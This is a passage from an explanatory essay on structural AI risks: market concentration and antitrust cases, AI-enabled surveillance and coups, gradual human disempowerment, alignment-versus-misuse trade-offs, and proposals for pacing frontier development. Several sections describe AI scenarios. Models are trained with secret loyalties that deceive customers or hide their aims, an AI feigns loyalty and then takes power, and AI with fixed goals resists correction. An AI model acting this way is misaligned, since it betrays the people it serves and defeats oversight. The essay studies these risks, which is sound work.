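Low prices may not last either. Many observers in 2024 thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. In the example, a price near $20 is great for customers, but no firm recovers its development costs. Early internet platforms also competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most had disappeared and the survivors could charge more. Frost and colleagues cite research that finds a similar life cycle in other innovative industries. Current competition is therefore real evidence against a monopoly in models today, but much weaker evidence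 against one in ten years.

### Whether competition erodes other values

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe argues that competition itself could be dangerous. If people will give up safety to get ahead, they may also give up anything else they value that gets in the way of winning, which Dafoe calls value erosion. Possible current examples include the loss of privacy, relative equality and "non-monopolistic markets". In the long run, competition could favour countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values, making those values very hard to change.

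A commenter under the essay found this confusing, because competition often rewards safety and it seemed odd to call a non-monopolistic market a value. The commenter argued that governments, which face little competition, had done much of the damage to privacy, and that consumers had willingly traded away more of it for cheaper services. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but blamed externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. On this view, advanced AI would not be a big problem if it endangered only its developers and their customers. Another reader objected that car makers took decades to make seat belts standard. The commenter replied that only 2% of buyers took seat belts when Ford offered them for $27.

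Dafoe answered that externalities can make a race much worse, but that people can also lose a lot without them. In an all-pay auction, for example, every bidder pays and only the highest bidder gets the prize. If two evenly matched bidders compete for a prize worth $10 million, standard theory predicts that each will spend $5 million on average. Together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, although they hurt nobody except each other. AI companies are only partly like these bidders, because their spending also produces better and cheaper models, which benefit their customers.

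Monopoly is a better example of value erosion than the commenter allowed, partly because of externalities. Someone who pays $40 for a service instead of $120 chooses sensibly. But if everyone does so, the smaller company charging $120 closes, and the survivor can later raise its price to just below what a new competitor would have to charge. Each customer's choice makes the others a little worse off, and no customer can keep the market competitive by paying $120 alone.

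Competition officials are more inclined to see rivalry as a protection. In September 2026, the EU's antitrust chief said that it mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), warn that market power in AI would do a "double harm" by lowering the wages of displaced workers and raising the price of AI. Both views are compatible with Dafoe's, because rivalry can hold prices down and still push companies to skip safety tests.

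### Dominance from scale alone

A company could reach 100 million users simply because its costs are lower, without signing exclusive contracts or asking the government for anything. Its AI could work as intended, with nobody using it unethically. Replacing its managers would then change little, because any other company of that size would have the same advantage. This is a structural risk by the one-agent test, and it is the case Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clause describes.

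When one company dominates a market, nothing has obviously gone wrong yet. The OECD's infrastructure paper says that concentration is "not inherently problematic", since high profits may reward a company for costly research and encourage more of it. Competition law generally punishes a dominant company only if it abuses its position. But customers with no good alternative depend on the company's restraint, and republican philosophers object to that dependence.

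Fines make little sense here because there is no offence to deter. Breaking the company into ten would raise the total cost of building models from $1 billion to $10 billion, since each part would have to build its own. That might still be worthwhile if competition led to better models. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring a dominant company to offer similar customers the same terms, as in the regulation of public utilities. They also discuss public datasets, common technical standards that make switching easier, and quick access for outsiders to the leading labs' best tools.

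The European Commission is considering something similar for cloud computing. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). Gatekeepers have extra duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first. Neither service meets the Act's usual size thresholds, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*. The Commission relied instead on high switching costs and the growing importance of AI tools in companies' choice of cloud provider.

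### Dominance through exclusionary deals

A company can also become or stay dominant through agreements that keep competitors out. *The AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, lists high fixed costs, economies of scale and, in some cases, strategic behaviour by dominant firms among the forces that shape AI markets. Such behaviour can be hard to recognise because a harmful deal may look like an ordinary discount.

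Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. It has to buy 80 from the dominant supplier because its customers insist on them, but it could buy the other 20 from a rival. The dominant supplier charges $100 per chip and offers 10% off the whole order if the computer maker buys all 100 from it. All 100 would then cost $9,000, while 80 without the discount would cost $8,000. To win the order for the other 20, the rival has to charge less than $1,000 in total, or under $50 each, which is less than half the dominant supplier's full price.

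The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over loyalty rebates that it said worked this way. The EU's highest court finally threw out that part of the case in 2024 because the economic analysis was inadequate. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* uses the case to show how hard such conduct is to prove. When the OECD wrote the paper in 2025, no authority had completed an enforcement action directly concerning AI infrastructure.

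Authorities have several deals to examine. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals, according to Korinek and Vipra. The US Justice Department is now asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. A longer investigation covers Nvidia's stakes in other firms and whether it put pressure on buyers. Neither investigation is a finding that Nvidia broke the law.

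Exclusionary deals don't fit well into the categories of accident, misuse and structural risk. They aren't accidents, because no AI system malfunctions when a company signs an exclusive contract. Even a broad definition of misuse doesn't clearly cover them, because the company may be abusing its market position but isn't using AI unethically. And if competition would recover once the company stopped, the risk isn't structural by the one-agent test.

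A structural perspective still helps to explain why such deals work. In the earlier market, a model costs $1 billion to develop and $20 per user to run. If the dominant company ties up 60 million of the 100 million users, a newcomer can reach at most 40 million, and its average cost can't fall below $45. The contract harms the newcomer by keeping it small. Economies of scale give the company a motive to demand exclusivity, but doing so is still a choice, which the structural account doesn't cover. A lawyer would ask whether the company would have stayed dominant without the deal.

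If the answer is no, the natural remedy is to ban the conduct or block the merger. Nvidia dropped its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, after several authorities raised concerns. But companies can avoid the usual form of a merger. Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal, and the Justice Department is examining whether it chose that arrangement to escape review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. A sale can also escape review because the company's revenue is small. Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million is below the level at which the EU would normally review its sale, as Bologa notes.

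### A dominant firm that shapes the law

A dominant company may also try to change the rules it operates under. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained to President Trump about export restrictions on its chips, and the government later relaxed them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. The complaint may not have caused the change, and companies are generally free to lobby.

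Motives can be hard to judge too, because a company might sincerely want a safety measure that also protects its position. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

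A dominant company can influence a government without lobbying it. If a government's AI services run on Nvidia's chips and software, officials may hesitate to investigate Nvidia even if the company never contacts them. That influence is structural, and the government could reduce it by buying from several suppliers and making sure it can switch between them. When a company does lobby, suitable remedies include publishing its contacts with officials and strengthening rules on conflicts of interest. If it bribes someone, prosecutors can charge the people involved.

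The one-agent test gives different results depending on how concentrated a market is. When ten similar companies want the same law, silencing one makes little difference because the other nine will ask for it. When one company has 90% of a market, its conduct matters much more because few others have the same interest or the same access to a president. Dominance can arise without anybody planning it, but later harms can then depend largely on what a few managers choose to do.

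## Where authoritarian rule and seizures of power fit

A government can usually regulate or break up a company that has grown too powerful, but if the government itself escapes control, there may be nobody above it to do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not discuss authoritarian rule in 2019, although they mentioned eroded privacy as a harm that can arise unintentionally. Dafoe discussed authoritarian rule briefly in a 2020 essay. He suggests thinking of AI as a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which changes society through many ordinary uses and without superintelligence. The dangers he sees from this angle include authoritarian surveillance and control and, at the extreme, a "robust totalitarianism" that could cover the whole world and lock in bad values permanently.

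The essay names these dangers without explaining how they would arise. Later work has more to say about that.

### How AI could strengthen a ruler

Surveillance takes a lot of labour. Suppose a secret police force has 1,000 analysts who each work 40 hours a week, and an analyst needs ten hours a week to follow one person's calls, messages and movements. The force can watch 4,000 people. If software does most of the reading and leaves six minutes of work a week per person, the same staff can watch 400,000. False alarms would use up some of the time saved, but the force could still watch far more people without new powers or recruits.

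Rulers need people for much more than surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly thought this dependence had pushed states to become more responsive. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security services, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others rebel.

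AI could reduce that dependence. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on workers' wages and spending. A year-long strike by half the workers could cost it $40 billion. If AI companies' profits later supply $90 billion and workers only $10 billion, the same strike would cost it $5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, however, so countries that already have strong democratic institutions may be less exposed. But unlike an oil state, a state with advanced AI might not need human police officers.

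Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That protection would disappear if machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed one person. The argument concerns advanced AI, including systems that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Such AI would be far more capable than anything available when the report came out, and more capable than cheap surveillance requires.

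Lock-in is harder to establish. Dictators lose power when their allies turn on them, mass protests break out, they lose a war or they die. Forethought suggests that a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI, and Kulveit and colleagues add that the state might predict protests and stop them early. A country far ahead in AI might have no foreign rival able to defeat it, and AI systems might keep pursuing a ruler's goals into the distant future. These last two possibilities are the most speculative, and a permanent regime would probably need both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

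### An elected government expands surveillance

Suppose an elected government passes a law that connects the country's street cameras, phone records and tax files, and lets the police search them with AI. The courts uphold the law, and the police use the system to catch burglars and fraudsters. This is not an accident, because the software works as its makers intended. Whether it is misuse depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues would call it misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition requires the use to be unethical, and people will disagree about that when the system mostly catches burglars.

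Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Suppose tax inspectors are allowed to examine any business but have time for only 1% of them each year. With AI they could examine all of them, and so enforce the law evenly for the first time. Or they could examine every business owned by an opposition donor and still only 1% of the rest. Every inspection would be lawful, and many would uncover real offences. This would be misuse, but nobody could detect it from a single inspection, because the abuse lies in the choice of whom to inspect.

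Even if this government never does such a thing, the next one will inherit the system. Republican philosophers would already object, because citizens now depend on the restraint of whoever wins the next election. A structural perspective fits this case better than "accident" or "misuse". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* quotes the 2019 article's description of technology that "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful", and the surveillance system does this.

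An analyst taking this perspective would also ask why a government might keep a system it no longer trusts. A minister who switched it off would gain little, and voters might blame them for the next terrorist attack. Legislators could ease this pressure by making the law expire unless they renew it, so that keeping the system requires a decision too. They could also have an independent body check whom the inspectors choose to inspect, as well as whether each inspection was legal.

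### A head of state replaces reluctant officials

Forethought imagines a popular president who announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. The president demands that the systems put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on their legality. Some officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

The president could automate government work without planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have ordinary reasons to automate, since AI can work around the clock, apply rules consistently and perhaps reduce corruption. Leaders of all kinds also like obedient subordinates.

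Officials who can refuse orders are a check on their leaders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that the order is carried out is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems that never refuse take over 15 of the 20 jobs, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Real officials influence one another, and one refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals still alerted the public to what Nixon was doing, and he resigned the following August. If AI systems had been in those officials' place and complied quietly, the public would not have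 had that warning.

A president who uses obedient AI to break the law is misusing it by almost any definition. Replacing the officials may be lawful, though, and might well improve public services. Another of Forethought's examples combines accident, misuse and structural causes. An army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. People usually call this kind of design error an accident. A head of state who exploits the error is misusing the robots, and military competition, a structural cause, is part of the reason the army didn't catch it in time.

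Forethought's main proposal is to train AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. This is hard because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain a great deal of power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing models on as many ambiguous cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

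It also recommends that governments buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to seize power. Forethought concedes that a determined leader might remove such safeguards, but expects that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they came across an easy opportunity.

### A company leader turns the firm's model to political ends

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company withholds its strongest model from customers for a few months and asks it which politicians to fund, how to win over particular groups of voters and what wording in a bill would hold back competitors. Lobbyists and campaign consultants already do this kind of work, so it's hard to draw the line between ordinary politics and a grab for power. As Forethought notes, a model trained to refuse to help with coups would have the same difficulty, especially if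 it received only one request at a time.

Unlike other lobbyists, the executive has AI help that nobody else can get. Companies already use new models internally for months before release. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a delay of a few months could mean a very large difference in capability between internal and public models. The executive may also be exempt from restrictions on ordinary employees, and could demand unmonitored access on the grounds of productivity.

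In Forethought's more extreme version, an executive has models trained to serve that executive secretly while appearing to serve customers, including governments. To show that this is possible, researchers have built models that hide their aims. Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. It would be easier if AI replaced those colleagues. Detection may also improve, but outside auditors would need tools about as good as the company's and enough access to the model and its training data to use them.

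An executive who did this would be misusing AI in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise calls the concentration of power "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Google DeepMind defines misuse more narrowly.

### Two gaps in Google DeepMind's definitions

A developer's own seizure of power falls outside all four risk areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper counts deliberate harm by a user as misuse only if it goes "against the intent of the developer". If an executive who plans to seize power speaks for the developer, the plan is the developer's intent, and carrying it out isn't misuse. It isn't misalignment, because the AI does what the developer wants, and it isn't a mistake, because the harm is intended. It isn't a structural risk either, because section 4.4 excludes intended harm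 from that area.

One way to avoid this problem is to treat the company, not its leader, as the developer. An executive who defied the board or the company's published rules would then be a user acting against the developer's intent. But this doesn't help if the board approves of the plan or the executive controls the board. The same problem arises with governments. By this definition, a secret police force that uses a model to spy on dissidents is misusing it if it stole the model, but not if the developer approved of the spying.

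The paper does warn that AI may concentrate power in the hands of the individuals who control it, because automation makes a bad actor less dependent on help from other people. It also says that its four areas may leave things out. The definition suits the paper's purpose of planning what a developer can do about dangerous outsiders, mainly by keeping them away from dangerous capabilities. Some of the proposed measures would also constrain insiders, such as limiting how many people can access a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) without anyone else's approval. But the plan relies on the developer to identify bad actors, so it offers little protection if the developer is the bad actor.

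The other gap concerns dictatorships. Section 4.4 excludes intended harm, but its examples include the danger that AI will enable unprecedented surveillance and lock in dictatorships. A dictator who buys surveillance software to stay in power intends both the surveillance and the lock-in.

The listing makes more sense if the unintended harm is the falling cost of repression. Engineers who improved face recognition so that people could unlock their phones did not mean to help the secret police. Unintended harm is a reasonable description of this general trend but not of a particular dictator's use of the technology, and a definition based on intent has to separate the two. The paper presents its examples as problems that others have pointed out, so it may not be applying the definition strictly to each one.

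These gaps matter because the paper plans only for misuse and misalignment. The plan covers a deliberate seizure of power by someone the developer opposes, which counts as misuse, but not one by the developer, which fits none of the paper's risk areas. It also leaves out dictatorship lock-in, which the paper sets aside with the other structural risks.

### People lose influence without anyone planning it

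Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, are mainly concerned with a process that doesn't require a coup. People influence the economy, the state and culture through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Companies supply coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because they do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

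AI that did most work better and more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence. Companies and armies would hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, as in Clarke and Whittlestone's example. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably and may be richer than today, but have little say in where the economy or the government is going. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

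Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion. If the companies succeeded, they would have more to spend the next time.

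Of the four cases, this one fits the structural category best. Every AI system might work as intended, and no single use of AI need be unethical. The process would be slow, involve many organisations and lead to a result nobody intended, so it meets both of Google DeepMind's definitions of a structural risk. Chin also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. But the process still includes many deliberate acts, such as a company lobbying against protection for workers, even if the company has no wish to end human control of society.

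Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. In the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or political influence may organise against it well before it can.

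This is a good reason not to regard the process as inevitable, and the lawsuits of 2026 show that some people are already organising. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who claim only that the risk is substantial. They also explain that resistance might fail because strikes and protests lose their force as fewer things depend on human work. Much therefore depends on whether serious opposition forms while employers and governments still need people. Conflict could also make a coup more likely. Forethought lists social turmoil caused by AI, including job losses, among the conditions that raise that risk.

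### The one-agent test when one actor dominates

For these four cases, the result of the one-agent test depends partly on whether the actor is a person or an organisation:

| Case | If one person acted differently | If one organisation acted differently |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance law | Little change if that person is a minister, whose successor inherits the system | Large change if the legislature repeals the law |
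| Obedient AI officials | Large change if that person is the head of state | Large change if the only capable supplier refuses to provide such AI |
| Company leader | Large change if that person is the leader | Large change if the company is far ahead of its rivals |
| Gradual loss of influence | Little change | Little change, since others would carry on |

As with dominant companies, how the risk is classified depends on how many actors hold the power. If nine of the ten developers in the earlier example dropped out, and the remaining one supplied the army, the police and the ministries, nearly all the remaining risk would depend on what that company and its leader did. On this reasoning, concentration turns a structural risk into a risk of agency. This is an inference from the one-agent test, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not draw it.

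A proponent of the structural view can reply that the leader's choices don't explain how one company came to supply the whole state. Part of the explanation is that the economics of AI favour large companies, and Forethought adds that governments might merge projects for security reasons. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also said that commercial and political power reinforce each other. Safeguards built into a model can't remove any of these causes.

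The reply is stronger if many people would be tempted by the same position. The one-agent test covers what would happen if the leader behaved differently, but not what would happen if somebody else got the job. If most of the likely candidates would abuse the power, replacing one with another does little to reduce the danger, which lies in the position itself.

The two views are compatible because they apply best at different times. While several companies or branches of government can still check one another, policymakers can work on the conditions that might let one of them dominate. Once one dominates, the outcome depends on a few people's choices, but everyone else may have lost the means to influence those choices. A risk can therefore pass the one-agent test easily even if nobody outside can reduce it. This is why Forethought wants its safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully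 help with a coup.

### Whether aligned AI makes misuse easier

The head of state and the company leader both need AI that reliably does what they want. Safety researchers work on much the same thing under the name of alignment. In a narrow technical sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that progress on alignment may reduce the danger that such AI takes power for itself but increase the danger that it hands power to whoever controls it. A would-be dictator could hardly use such AI to carry out a long plan unless it was aligned to some degree.

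Whether aligning an AI makes misuse easier depends largely on whose goals it serves. An AI that serves only a company's executives may ignore everyone else's interests. But the argument that alignment leads to misuse no longer works if the AI serves every being whose interests matter morally, because nobody is left out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment doesn't logically imply misuse. They see a trade-off that depends on the techniques people use, and they think several current techniques do make misuse easier.

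One common technique is to have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. If the company chooses raters who prefer honest and harmless answers, it gets a fairly honest and harmless model. With different raters or instructions, the same procedure could produce a model that flatters a president or helps to track dissidents. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a related technique in which an AI system does the rating, acknowledges that the technique also makes harmful systems easier to train. A model's designers can retrain it to remove safeguards that ordinary users would have to find a way around.

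Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish AI whose goals match its controllers' goals at one moment from AI whose goals change as its controllers' goals do. Suppose a president takes office intending to respect the constitution, but decides three years later to ignore an election result. AI that had adopted the president's original goals might refuse to help, while AI that followed the president's current wishes would comply. A serious drawback of fixed goals is that an AI system with the wrong ones might resist correction.

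A very capable system could also aim to resist misuse, and might be good at it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers can count on this. Customers want assistants that do as they ask, and many safety researchers want AI that people can correct, but people can also redirect such AI towards bad ends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion somewhat speculative because they looked at only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly.

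Neglecting alignment wouldn't reliably prevent coups either. As Forethought points out, a leader might seize power with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and then lose power to the AI.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures to avoid the trade-off between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse by people more often than technical measures do. Independent risk assessments, clear legal liability and less intense races between developers could reduce both risks. They are less sure about publishing the weights of powerful models, which would let anyone misuse the models or remove their safeguards but would also keep a small group from having sole access to them.

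## How curing a race can concentrate power

Easing the race between developers would reduce several of the dangers described so far, but somebody has to enforce the slower pace. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and most of the risk remains. If the companies all agree to slow down, each can still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others need a way to detect and punish cheating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed monitoring and punishment among the conditions for a successful agreement, but they did not discuss how much power an enforcer would need.

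Suppose a developer can gain $1 billion by secretly breaking a limit on training, and keeps the gain even if it is caught. A fine deters the developer only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $1 billion. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 billion. If they work inside the company and catch eight in ten, it only has to exceed $1.25 billion. The enforcer therefore needs very heavy penalties, very close access to the company's work, or a good deal of both. Whoever has those powers could also use them to favour one company over another.

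### What the two treaties achieved

Neither of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two examples of successful cooperation relied on a powerful enforcer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at first let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites, and in 1974 they cut this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. Each country watched the other with its own satellites, and a joint commission discussed complaints. Neither built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty lasted, though both went on adding nuclear warheads for years. The treaty also survived a serious Soviet violation, a large radar built near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989. No court could punish it, and the United States' main threat was to leave the treaty and build more defences. The treaty gave nobody new authority, but only two governments had to agree to it,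 and they already held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol achieved more and needed slightly more elaborate rules. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join, and richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, even for members who voted against it. This moves some power from individual states to the group, but only over the listed chemicals.

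Both agreements were fairly easy to check from a distance. Satellites can detect a large radar, and when emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. AI is harder to check because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions. An agreement on AI would probably need inspectors inside the buildings, which would make its enforcer more intrusive than either treaty's.

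### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes this reasoning to a much more drastic conclusion. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need material difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

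Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

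Suppose a million people could build the easy bomb and ten of them would use it. If police stop five, the other five bombs still go off, and because police can't tell in advance who the ten are, they have to watch all million people. Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention appears. A different kind of black ball would give states strong reasons to strike first, as in the example of nuclear deterrence. Watching individuals would not help much in that case, so the remedy would be stronger global governance.

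Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says it can't settle any policy without other considerations. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Strong governance is also dangerous. If worldwide surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but brought a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, it would add slightly more risk than it removed. These numbers are invented, but nobody has good ones, and the hypothesis addresses only the risk of devastation, not the risk of tyranny.

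The urn metaphor also makes invention look more like luck than it is. Governments and companies choose which research to fund, and they can sometimes foresee that a line of research is dangerous and avoid it. Bostrom suggests narrower measures against particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. That would concentrate one market without putting everybody under surveillance.

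The history of the atomic bomb also shows that an authority called in to control a danger may decide to win the race instead. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade other physicists to keep dangerous results secret. He and Albert Einstein later warned President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. After the war many of the scientists wanted international control, but by then they had little influence over nuclear policy.

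### One project or several

Some people have proposed merging the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, so that there would be no Western rival to race against. In the earlier example of ten developers, leaving only one would cut the chance of a disaster from 89.3% to 20%. To do as well without a merger, regulators would have to cut each developer's risk to about 2.2%. But the 20% figure holds only if a project with everyone's staff and computers would take no more risks than one company does now. It also leaves out what the project's leaders might do with their power if the technology worked.

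Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western AGI projects with keeping them separate. A merger would probably reduce racing within the West, though teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Rivalry can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

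The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend a year on safety without being overtaken. However, China might respond with a merger of its own, and a large government-backed project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had justified the merger as the way to beat China might also find it harder to order a pause when one was most needed. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

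Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts could discover that somebody had built a secret loyalty into a model. The project would work more closely with the government, and without competitors it would have less reason to sell its best systems. The government could counter this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But a monopoly would sell good products only as long as such a policy stayed in force, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them to survive. Forethought's best guess is that merging would be "probably net bad", mainly because of concentrated power, but it says this is very uncertain.

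*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, still concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. This matters because separate projects are safer only if somebody makes them keep to such standards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a project far enough ahead could decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to hand power back to others.

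### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Until 2026 this debate was mostly about hypothetical institutions. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They wanted the tools to exist but left open who would operate them.

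In September, Dario Amodei (2026) gave a more specific answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and the antitrust suit against four of them suggests this worry was realistic.

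In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and again before release. Under the proposal, as *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run. An agency would set capability thresholds that a model could cross only if its safety and security had improved enough to match. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days.

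Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but only for 14 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what the argument about unilateral restraint predicts, since a company will accept a longer delay if its competitors must accept it too. The difference may also partly reflect caution about an untested rule, as Amodei describes the 14-day period as an experiment that may grow longer.

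OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the proposal specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. Leaving these out avoids creating a powerful regulator, but means each company has to trust the others.

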